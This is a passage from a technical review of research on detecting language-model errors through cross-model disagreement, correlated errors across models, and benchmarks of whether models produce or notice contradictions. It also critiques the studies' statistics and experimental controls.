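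A simple case shows how much depends on this condition. Let model B check model A by answering the same questions, with a warning whenever the two answers differ in meaning. Let $a$ be the share of A's right answers that B repeats, and $s$ the share of A's wrong answers that B repeats. The warning then catches $1-s$ of the errors and falsely flags $1-a$ of the right answers. As with keep-or-withdraw decisions, a two-level score like this converts directly into an AUROC:

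$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + (1-s) - (1-a)}{2} = \frac{1 + a - s}{2}$$

If B repeats 80% of A's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.80. If B instead repeats 60% of the wrong ones, the AUROC falls to 0.60. The ensemble needs models that agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. Variety alone is not enough, because models that disagree about everything have a low $a$ as well as a low $s$.

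### Ten answers from one model or two from each of five

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the idea at a matched budget. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers (Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5) on ten tasks, including question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. To score one model, which we can call the target, they take its answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and the answers $r^{(i)}_1, \dots, r^{(i)}_n$ of each comparison model $i$, of which there are $m$. Similarity is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of two answers. The within-model term is the target's average dissimilarity to itself:

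$$U_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(r_k, r_j)$$

The total is its average dissimilarity to the other models, and the cross-model term is the difference between the two:

$$U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}\big(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\big), \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{within}}$$

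The paper presents the total as the sum of two complementary kinds of uncertainty, but the within-model term cancels, so the combined score is just cross-model dissimilarity. In the example from the first section, similarity was 0.95 within the model and 0.40 across models, which gives a combined score of 0.60. The score would still be 0.60 if within-model similarity were only 0.50. Inconsistency within the model affects the score only indirectly, because answers that differ from each other can't all match the other models' answers. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of two alternatives, comparing a model with itself and comparing it with other models.

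Each method used ten answers per question, either ten from the target or two from each of the five models. The AUROCs below are averages over the five targets. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracies on 100 questions per set.

| Question set | Ten answers from the target | Two answers from each of five models | Wrong answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 183 |
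| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 23 |
| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 28 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 385 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 208 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 | 236 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 129 |

The average improved on all ten sets, by up to 0.15. The HotpotQA result is reasonably reliable, but the CoQA and WMT16 results are not, because each target made only three to nine errors there. Qwen made three on CoQA, so its rise from 0.47 to 0.60 on that set is weak evidence of improvement. The paper's intervals are about half as wide as ordinary ones because they come from repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the questions. When the researchers pooled all models and tasks, the improvement was 0.04, from 0.707 to 0.746.

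Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. In a separate test of sampling budgets on TriviaQA, the same comparison gave 0.75 against 0.87, nearly three times the advantage in the table. For WMT16, an experiment with different weightings lists the combined score at 0.38, below chance. The direction of the result is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

In the budget test, sampling twenty answers from the target raised its average AUROC only to 0.77, while a single answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. Extra sampling therefore doesn't explain the five models' advantage on this set. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested copies of the target with noise added to their weights. These copies sometimes helped, but less than models from other developers did.

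To study confident errors, the researchers took the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model term across all tasks. Among these, the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Pooling tasks can create such a gap alone, since tasks differ in difficulty and typical wording, but a similar gap appeared on average within each task among the most consistent third of answers. The researchers report no AUROC for these subsets, so we don't know how many confident errors a threshold on the cross-model term would catch.

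The score did poorly where many different answers are acceptable. Two good summaries may share few words or ideas, so other models can appear to disagree with the target even when it is right, which makes $a$ in the formula above low. Across the tasks, the cross-model term worked better the more the models succeeded on the same questions (correlation 0.72), and worse the more they succeeded on different ones (−0.72). This goes against the intuition that an ensemble should consist of specialists, because when only one member knows the answer, the others' wrong answers count against the correct one. On GSM8K, the combined score lowered the AUROC for Llama, the most accurate of the five models there, from 0.73 to 0.63.

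On SimpleQA, whose questions have a single short answer, the combined score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Although these questions should suit the method, 0.58 is only slightly better than chance (0.5). These two models and the five small ones are well over a year old. Whether the advantage holds for stronger models depends mostly on whether those models share more of their errors.

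### How often models share a wrong answer

Language models apparently tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the stored answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

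Suppose B repeats 80% of A's right answers and is wrong on 70% of the questions that A gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions that both get wrong, $s$ is 0.23 and the AUROC of the disagreement warning is 0.78. If they do so on 60% of those questions, $s$ is 0.42 and the AUROC is 0.69.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. In the collection of 71 models, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two models each one standard deviation above average. Having the same developer added only two percentage points in that collection and seven in the larger one, where sharing a base architecture added another eight. Choosing ensemble members from different developers therefore helps, but the benefit can be small compared with the increase in shared errors as members become more accurate.

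Models from different developers can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. In an ensemble, the two models would effectively count as one.

The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, and exam writers try to make at least one of them plausible. If models that had nothing in common chose the three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they would still agree 54% of the time:

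$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$$

High agreement is therefore weak evidence that models learned their mistakes from the same source. The cause hardly matters for monitoring, because an error that two models share produces no disagreement. The figures may be too pessimistic for free text, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues had a judge model answer the questions and counted another model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most of all for models from its own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This would be especially harmful in a test of an ensemble, because a judge without an answer key marks the errors it shares with the members as correct. The members fail to flag these same errors, so the ensemble's AUROC comes out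 too high. A judge that compares answers with a reference is much less prone to this problem.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), has newer and stronger models. Fifteen of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of all fifteen was right 84.3% of the time, and Gemini alone was right 90.5% of the time. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If that average includes questions that only one model missed, it is inflated, since a single model always agrees with itself.)

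Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to these shared errors. Unequal skill probably matters as well. The members' accuracies range from 57.7% to 90.5% and average 74.6%, so the vote beat the typical member by almost ten points and lost to the best one partly because the weakest member counted equally. A vote among the top four would separate the two explanations. The paper also points out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions and takes this as a sign that the collective "knows" the answer. But fifteen independent random guessers would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions:

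$$1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 0.987$$

The models also clustered by capability rather than by developer, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. However, the clustering used agreement on all questions, and two models that are each right nine times out of ten will often agree even if they make different errors.

Even when a vote is less accurate than its best member, disagreement among the models can be a useful warning that an answer is wrong. All fifteen models were right on 95 of the questions, and all fifteen were wrong on five. A system that answered only when they were unanimous would therefore have been right at least 95% of the time, while answering about a third of the questions. To judge self-monitoring, this system should be compared with Gemini answering only the third of the questions it was most sure of, a comparison that can't be made from the vote's accuracy alone.

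### What fifteen models are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated estimates contain. Suppose $n$ models each make a numerical error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of models has an error correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big)$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent models would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

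$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.69$, fifteen models are equivalent to only $15/(1 + 14 \times 0.69) \approx 1.4$ uncorrelated models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, here 1.45.

The correlation of 0.69 comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1. Several correlations are available from their data, and they answer different questions:

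| Errors compared | Correlation | Fifteen are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers from the same model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Single answers from two different models | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Average errors of two different models | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| The same, after removing a trend common to all models | 0.69 | 1.4 |

The trend is that every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. The value of 0.69 measures how much the models' errors still coincide beyond that trend. For an ensemble that takes one answer from each model, 0.59 is the more relevant figure. On that figure, fifteen models are worth 1.6 independent ones. With either value, different models are worth only slightly more than copies of one model.

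The formula assumes that all models are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the system takes a plain average. It also leaves out any overall bias that the models share, which averaging doesn't reduce. The correlation depends on the questions as well as the models, because errors in the answer key and badly worded questions shift every model's measured error in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the problems as possibly having wrong answers and found that removing them changed little. Names and dates can't be averaged, so the figure of 1.4 shouldn't be applied to a vote on the target of sotorasib.

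More importantly, the effective number concerns the accuracy of an average, while a monitor needs disagreement that tracks errors. The same assumptions allow a rough extension. Write each model's error as a shared part $S$ plus a private part $u_i$. The difference between two models' answers is

$$(S + u_1) - (S + u_2) = u_1 - u_2$$

The error that the models share cancels when their answers are compared. If it is unrelated to the errors specific to each model, disagreement contains no information about it. This shared error accounts for a fraction $r$ of the error variance, here 69%. Real ensembles may do somewhat better, because hard questions can increase both kinds of error. This remains a prediction, because the study measured the teams' accuracy and did not test whether their disagreement predicted their errors.

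Teams of thirty copies of one model had an error only 1.7% lower (the median across models) than a single copy. Mixing five models of similar accuracy lowered the error by 6.6% compared with teams of five copies of each model. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of only the most accurate model. All the models answered with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before giving an estimate.

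The study also found that when teams of five copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own twice, the spread within the teams fell by 93%, while the error that the copies shared was practically unchanged. A monitor that measured disagreement after the discussion would report near-certainty about answers that were as wrong as before. Disagreement should therefore be measured before the members see each other's answers. The researchers draw no conclusion about discussions between different models, because a software fault showed some agents the wrong numbers.

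### One model checking another

A second model can check an answer without writing one of its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, by Gorbett and Jana (2026), measures how surprised the second model is by the first model's answer. It reads the question and the answer in one pass, which yields the probability $p_B$ that it would have given to each of the answer's $T$ tokens $y_t$. The score is the perplexity:

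$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_B(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Suppose "KRAS G12D" consists of three tokens to which the checker gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. The score is 2.9. If the checker had expected the last token too, giving it a probability of 0.9, the score would be 1.1. Reading an answer takes much less computation than generating one, particularly when the answer is long.

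On MMLU, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. On GSM8K, the advantage was smaller, at 0.62 against 0.58. On TriviaQA without supporting passages, the first model's own entropy did better, at 0.78 against 0.75. Surprise also depends on wording, since a checker that assigns a high probability to "1998" may assign a low one to "1 October 1998" even when both dates are right.

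The clearest failure came when Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA with passages. The surprise score had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. The two models' accuracies were only one percentage point apart. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a checker with similar gaps in its knowledge gives the first model's mistakes low surprise scores. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but an AUROC below 0.5 means the checker generally gave right answers higher surprise scores than wrong ones, which suggests that wording or some other property of the answers also affected the scores.

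The checker's advantage in accuracy mattered on TriviaQA with passages (rank correlation 0.63 over all pairs) but not on MMLU (0.12). The paper concludes that models of the same size from different families can check each other on MMLU, but models of the same size can differ in ability. In the best such pair, with an AUROC of 0.90, the checker answered 72% of the questions correctly and the model it checked answered 56%. No checker was less accurate than the model it checked, so we don't know how well the method works for an organisation's best model, which has no better model to check it.

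Comparing the two models' final answers worked better than measuring surprise. For pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points, the mean AUROC on MMLU was 0.76 for comparing answers and 0.75 for surprise, and on GSM8K it was 0.90 and 0.62. Comparing answers did well on GSM8K because some of the checkers solved 90% of the problems, so comparing answers with theirs was nearly the same as marking against the key. Such a system catches errors because one model is better at mathematics, and a user with access to that model could have asked it directly.

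Many ensembles give their members different roles, with or without different models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) varied the roles and the models separately. Every system received the same evidence for the same 300 claims. The simplest was a single judge, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The most elaborate, called a Tribunal, had two roles that proposed quotations for and against the claim. An auditor then assessed each quotation without being told which side it was meant to support, and a program derived a verdict from the accepted quotations or abstained.

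The single judge was right on 186 of the 300 claims. Asking it five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised this to 196. The Tribunal alone was right on 164, because it abstained on almost half of the claims. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the single judge's elsewhere gave 195 correct verdicts. This combination and the majority vote used similar numbers of tokens (roughly 21,000 and 19,000 per claim), so the roles added no benefit over repetition. However, a test on 300 claims could easily miss a difference of three points or less.

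Changing the auditor made little difference to the Tribunal's accuracy. Its verdicts were right 79% of the time with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen in every role, and 77% with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the auditor. Pavlíček and colleagues report that using an auditor from another model family also did not make the verdicts more independent of the single judge. The models were reading supplied evidence, and they may differ less in how they read evidence than in what they remember.

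The Tribunal's abstentions gave some information about the judge's errors. The judge was right on 73% of the claims where the 9-billion-parameter Tribunal reached a verdict and on 48% of those where it abstained. The fair comparison for the 73% would be the judge's accuracy on the 200 claims where its own five readings agreed.

The study also shows that a larger model isn't always a better checker. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge was right on only 156 claims, 30 fewer than the smaller judge, because it answered "not enough information" far more often. When it did decide, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller judge.

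### What a better score leaves open

Earlier proposals for ensembles often lacked most of these comparisons. A typical example is Naik (2024), *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation*, which reports that having models validate content by consensus raised precision from 73.1% to 93.9% on 78 cases. The starting precision corresponds to 57 right answers out of 78. If the framework only released or withheld those answers, 93.9% must be 46 right out of 49 released, or 31 out of 33. In either case, it withheld at least 29 answers, of which at least 11 were right.

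Withholding cases at random would have left the precision near 73%, so agreement between the models was informative. But a single model that withheld its 29 least consistent answers might have done as well, and so might one better model that answered everything. The gain could come from repetition, one strong model or the variety of models, and precision alone does not show which. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for 46 out of 49 runs from about 83% to 98%.

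Separating the explanations requires several controls, all applied to the same fixed set of answers because voting would also change the accuracy.

**Copies of one model.** A test should compare the ensemble with one model that gives the same number of answers, and measure similarity among the answers the same way for both. It should repeat this with each member as the single model, because averaging the members' results hides how well the strongest one does. If the ensemble uses different roles or prompts, the copies should get them too. Courchaine and colleagues built their ensemble from copies of one model, so it can't show any benefit from using different models.

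Experimenters should compare the ensemble with the best single model, chosen on separate questions so that they don't pick a model that was merely lucky on the test. They must also compare the two when both answer the same share of questions. In the Colombian test, Gemini answered every question and got 9.5% wrong. An ensemble that abstained on a tenth of the questions and got 9% of the rest wrong would have been barely better.

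The test should also have a single stronger model answer each question once, and use its disagreement with the target as the uncertainty score. In a conventional model, computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so ten answers from 8-billion-parameter models take about as much computation as one answer of the same length from an 80-billion-parameter model. Hamidieh and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to mark answers against the key. The same model, answering without the key, could have served as this control with about as much computation as the ensemble. The fact-checking results show that "stronger" has to mean more accurate on the task in question.

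A comparison between one model and several should match the number of tokens each side uses as well as the number of samples, counting the tokens spent on discussion, auditing and comparing answers. Time can differ even when tokens match. On a single graphics processor, the five-model system that Hamidieh and colleagues tested took 392 seconds, against 244 for one model, because the machine had to load each model in turn. With five processors, it took about 78 seconds. If either side has a threshold or weights to tune, both should get the same number of marked questions for tuning.

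**Members grouped by developer.** Experimenters should compare ensembles drawn from one developer with ensembles drawn from several, at similar accuracy. Otherwise the mixed ensemble may win only because it contains a better model, or lose because accurate models share more errors. Removing one developer's models at a time shows whether the result depends on a single group. Labels such as "Google" or "open-weight" are only a first approximation, since text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 make nearly identical errors. It is better to measure $a$ and $s$ for every pair of members on a separate set of marked questions, and to treat two members as one if they repeat nearly all of each other's mistakes.

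## Whether systems notice contradictions

If two models name different targets for the drug sotorasib, they disagree, but neither has contradicted itself. A contradiction requires a single source to assert both claims, so an ensemble contradicts itself only if it gives the user both answers.

### What counts as a contradiction

*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses a strict definition of contradiction to grade models' final answers. An answer contains a contradiction if it makes incompatible claims about the same object, under the same conditions, and leaves the conflict unresolved. These requirements rule out common false alarms. "1998" and "1 October 1998" differ in detail, but both can be true. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 90 °C on a high mountain, but these claims apply under different conditions. If a model writes "G12D" and then explicitly corrects it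 to "G12C", the conflict is resolved.

Whether claims can be true together also depends on what the grader takes for granted. "Anna is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Anna's mother" exclude each other only because of what motherhood is. If the grader took every known fact for granted, each false statement would count as a contradiction, and the word would mean no more than "error". A test should therefore fix the background in advance, usually as the supplied premises $P$ plus the meanings of the words. Claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$ that a system still asserts are then contradictory if no possible situation makes

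$$P \wedge c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_n$$

true.

Judge models apply such a definition poorly to free text. Wang and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 2,500 responses and found that the judges detected repetition and leaked draft reasoning more reliably than contradictions. One judge, Hy3, missed 30% of the contradictions that annotators had labelled, and about half of those it flagged were not contradictions according to the annotators. The researchers had deliberately included many disputed responses, so judges may do better on ordinary text.

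### Three answers that cannot all be true

Contradictions can also be spread over more than two statements. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, give an example with three points on a line. A model says that A is to the left of B, that B is to the left of C, and that C is between A and B. Three points have only six possible orders:

| Order, left to right | A is left of B | B is left of C | C is between A and B |
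|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | true | true | false |
| A, C, B | true | false | true |
| B, A, C | false | true | false |
| B, C, A | false | true | true |
| C, A, B | true | false | false |
| C, B, A | false | false | false |

For any two of the claims, one of the orders makes both true, but no order makes all three true. A monitor that compares answers two at a time will therefore find no contradiction. The entailment check behind semantic entropy has this limitation, as do most other text comparisons, because they work on pairs. If three members of an ensemble had each made one of the claims, comparing any two members would also reveal no conflict.

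Checking larger groups of answers one by one soon takes a lot of computation. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in total.

### How a solver supplies the label

A logic solver avoids this by checking all the statements at once. It searches for values that make a set of formal statements true, or proves that there are none. The three claims become

$$x_A < x_B, \qquad x_B < x_C, \qquad (x_A < x_C < x_B) \lor (x_B < x_C < x_A)$$

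and the solver reports that they are unsatisfiable, meaning that no positions fit. If the experimenter removes the third claim, it finds a solution such as 1, 2 and 3. Many solvers also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that is already impossible. Here the core is all three claims. The core tells the experimenter where the conflict is, although a set can contain several cores and the solver may not return the smallest.

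Two checks also give the right answer to a question about whether the premises support a claim $q$:

| Premises with $q$ | Premises with "not $q$" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| possible | impossible | $q$ follows |
| impossible | possible | $q$ is ruled out |
| possible | possible | the premises leave $q$ open |
| impossible | impossible | the premises contradict each other |

The last two cases, premises with too little information and premises that conflict, are easy to confuse because a cautious person might answer "I can't tell" to both.

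### How often models contradict themselves

Most benchmarks measure whether a model produces contradictions. The experimenter asks linked questions and compares the answers, so the model doesn't have to detect the contradictions itself.

Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. A base question might state that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, and ask whether the ground is wet. The other four change its logical form or wording, so that the right answer to each follows from the answer to the first. One replaces the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining). Another asks, "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"

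| Model | Base question right | All five questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call a family consistent only if all five answers are right, so a model that made the same mistake five times would fail without contradicting itself. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4-mini, which gave conflicting answers in 38.6% of the families, answering the base question correctly and at least one of the others incorrectly.

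The distinction matters more for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, which passed only 10 of the 50 families about "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions and was wrong each time. Giving that answer to all five questions in a family would have been overcautious but consistent. In the published counts, however, one of the five question types accounts for only five of the 119 answers, so this can have happened in at most five families. At least 35 of the 40 failures therefore mix "Cannot be determined" with a definite answer.

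The benchmark uses passive-voice versions of its questions as a control for wording. GPT-5.4-mini was right on both the base question and its passive-voice version in 98.7% of the families that had one, compared with 72.4% for the contrapositive and 84.6% for double negation. Some of the trouble with negation may come from ambiguity in English, since "no" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean that the ground is wet or that it isn't. This ambiguity doesn't explain errors on the contrapositive of the rain question, which ends with the same plain question as the original. At its default setting, GPT-5.4 passed only half of the families with stacked negations, and the study has no human results for comparison.

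Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, look for conflicts across a whole set of answers. Their 390 case files describe situations such as a schedule or a set of access rules, with about five linked questions per set. For each question, the model says whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown. It then translates its answer into logic: "entailed" adds the statement, "contradicted" adds its negation and "unknown" adds nothing. If $\psi_i$ is the translation of answer $i$ and $\phi(P)$ that of the premises, the record after $t$ answers is

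$$\mathcal{B}_t = \phi(P) \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_t$$

and a solver checks whether it is still satisfiable.

When DeepSeek-R1 answered the questions separately, 80% of its answers were right, but only 56% of the answer sets were satisfiable, meaning all the answers could be true together. A majority vote over 20 attempts per question raised accuracy to 86% but consistency only to 63%, because voting treats each question on its own. The repair system, in which the solver identifies conflicting answers and the model revises them, raised consistency to 94%, with 85% accuracy. Consistency in four other models rose from 46–55% to 88–92%.

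Much of the rise in consistency follows from the design. The system filters answers with the same kind of check that later scores them. If two attempts at repair fail, it changes the new answer to "unknown", which cannot conflict with anything, so a system that answered "unknown" to every question would score 100%. Salla and colleagues reply that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A simpler version of the system, which only replaces conflicting answers with "unknown", raised DeepSeek-R1's consistency from 62% to 92%. With five questions per set, this should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by about six percentage points, but the reported rise is one point.

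The paper also gives two baseline accuracies for DeepSeek-R1, 80% and 68%. It reports both that a solver verified all the labels and that the solver verified the labels for only 50 cases. The gap between getting answers right and keeping sets of answers consistent is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The solver detects contradictions in this system, so the system as a whole can be said to detect them if the translations are accurate. Annotators accepted about 93% of the translations. If each answer had an independent 7% chance of a faulty translation, about 30% of five-answer sets would contain at least one. Salla and colleagues report that the faulty translations they found led the system to answer "unknown", which prevents a missed conflict but also withdraws answers that may have been compatible. They don't report how often the system rejects a consistent set.

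### Tests of noticing

Lin and colleagues tested whether models give consistent answers and whether the same models notice contradictions. To measure consistency, they asked which of two artworks or historical figures came first, for every pair in a set of 20. They estimated how many answers would have to be reversed to leave a single consistent order. To measure whether the models noticed contradictions, they gave them 380 inputs about objects on an invented map. The stated distances and directions could not all be true, and the prompt told the model to report any inconsistency.

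| Model | Inconsistency, artworks | Inconsistency, ancient figures | Contradictory inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 58.4% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 36.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-4o contradicted itself less than o1-mini but flagged far fewer contradictions. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different material, but it shows why scoring well on consistency is poor evidence that a model notices contradictions.

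The noticing test includes no consistent maps as controls, so a program that always replied "inconsistent" would score 100%. Such a bias probably doesn't explain o4-mini's result, because the model got at least 97% of the relations right on consistent maps described in a similar way. However, the prompt for those maps did not offer "inconsistent" as an answer. GPT-4o got more than 70% of the same relations wrong, so it may have missed the contradictions because it couldn't keep track of the positions, rather than because it overlooked a conflict between statements it understood.

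The inputs may also be less varied than their number suggests. Twenty objects form exactly 380 ordered pairs, so the test may consist of 380 questions about one contradictory map. A result of 99% would then be strong evidence about that map but not about contradictions in general.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) planted a contradiction in a chain of rules running from "if $X_0$ then $X_1$" to "if $X_4$ then $X_5$". They told the model that $X_0$ is true and $X_2$ is false, then asked whether $X_5$ is true. Because the contradiction is in the middle of the chain, the model can't find it by matching words in the question. The options were "True", "False" and "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

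Of the seven instruction-tuned models, which answered without extended reasoning, six never chose it and one chose it once in 320 trials. Nine reasoning models chose it between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time. The position of the contradiction affected models differently. One 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 found 90% of the contradictions placed after the rules and 55% of those placed before them, while two larger models did better when the contradiction came first.

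These scores understate how often models notice contradictions, by an unknown amount, because the prompt did not define "Indeterminate" as the answer for conflicting premises. The label also combines the last two rows of the solver table. A model could notice the conflict and still answer "True", which is defensible in classical logic, where contradictory premises entail every statement. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

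The study includes consistent chains, and most models answered nearly all of them correctly, so false alarms were rare. However, the right answer to every consistent chain was "True", so a program that always answered "True" would score 100% on those chains and zero on the contradictory ones. Several instruction-tuned models scored very close to this. The consistent chains also have no extra statement where the contradictory chains have the contradiction, so they aren't matched controls. All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

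*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to multi-turn conversations. Each item pairs two conversations about the same document, one of which has a single planted flaw. In the self-contradiction items, the assistant makes a correct claim and later contradicts it by shifting a qualifier or reframing the claim. The judge model gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, identifies the flawed turn and chooses the right flaw from seven types.

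This requirement makes lucky guesses rare, and the better conversation offers a similar opportunity for the flaw but doesn't contain it. But the judge knows that one of the two is worse, so the test can't measure how often it would object to a sound conversation shown alone. The published ranking of 21 judges also combines results for all seven flaws. In 94 of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that passed the automatic checks, some judges caught the planted contradiction and others missed it. The judges always read someone else's conversation, so the results don't show whether a model would notice the same flaw in its own.

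### Why consistent answers can be false

If a solver finds no contradiction, the answers are consistent with each other, but they may still be false. Lin and colleagues imagine a model that gives coherent but useless answers, placing every country at the North Pole and giving each an area of one square metre.

How much consistency reveals depends on how tightly the questions constrain each other. With three points, a model can answer the three comparisons (A with B, B with C, A with C) in eight ways. Six of these give a consistent order and two are circular, but only one is entirely correct. Random answers would be consistent 75% of the time and entirely correct 12.5% of the time. With 20 points there are 190 comparisons, and random answers would almost never be consistent. Even consistent answers could give any of about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, only one of which is correct.

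The repaired answers in the study by Salla and colleagues show the same gap. For DeepSeek-R1, 15% of the final answers were wrong, but only 6% of the sets were inconsistent. If the sets are equally long, at least 15% of them must contain an error, so at least 9% were consistent but contained an error. If the errors were spread at random, that share would be about half of all sets.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, suggest that more consistent models can make more mistakes. They had ten models produce something with a stated property, such as an example of a concept, and later judge whether it had that property. Gemini 2.5, for instance, listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that the line had all of them. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even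 after adjustment for their accuracy on medical questions.

The evidence for this is limited. The relationship holds across the ten models ($p = 0.036$) but not between concepts within one model ($p = 0.66$), and leaving out one of the twelve consistency tests weakens it substantially. The relationship may also come partly from the measure, which counts a model as inconsistent when it rejects its own faulty output, even though a good monitor should reject it. A model that approves everything it wrote would therefore look consistent while catching no errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

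A test of contradictions has to distinguish an answer that corrects an earlier one from an answer that contradicts it without acknowledging the conflict. The record should show whether the system withdrew the first claim.

### Planting contradictions and matched controls

A better test starts with a consistent set of statements whose truth the experimenter knows. The experimenter makes two versions by adding or changing one statement in the same place. In the chain of rules, the contradictory version adds "$X_2$ is false", and the control adds "$Y_2$ is false", where $Y_2$ has no connection to the chain. Both versions have the same length and the same form of negative sentence, and a solver can confirm that only one is contradictory. The controls should also include cases likely to cause false alarms, such as an explicit correction, a more precise date or a claim that holds under different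 conditions. The right answers to the underlying questions should vary, so that giving the same reply every time scores badly.

When the test material is ordinary prose, a language model can write the versions, but people or a separate checker have to confirm that the contradiction is there. Of 131 self-contradiction items that passed Tang and colleagues' first check, 14 later failed because the finished conversations did not follow the plan, and 21 more because they contained other unsupported claims. The model that writes the material should also not be one of the models tested. GPT-5.5, which wrote the conversations, ranked second among the judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third.

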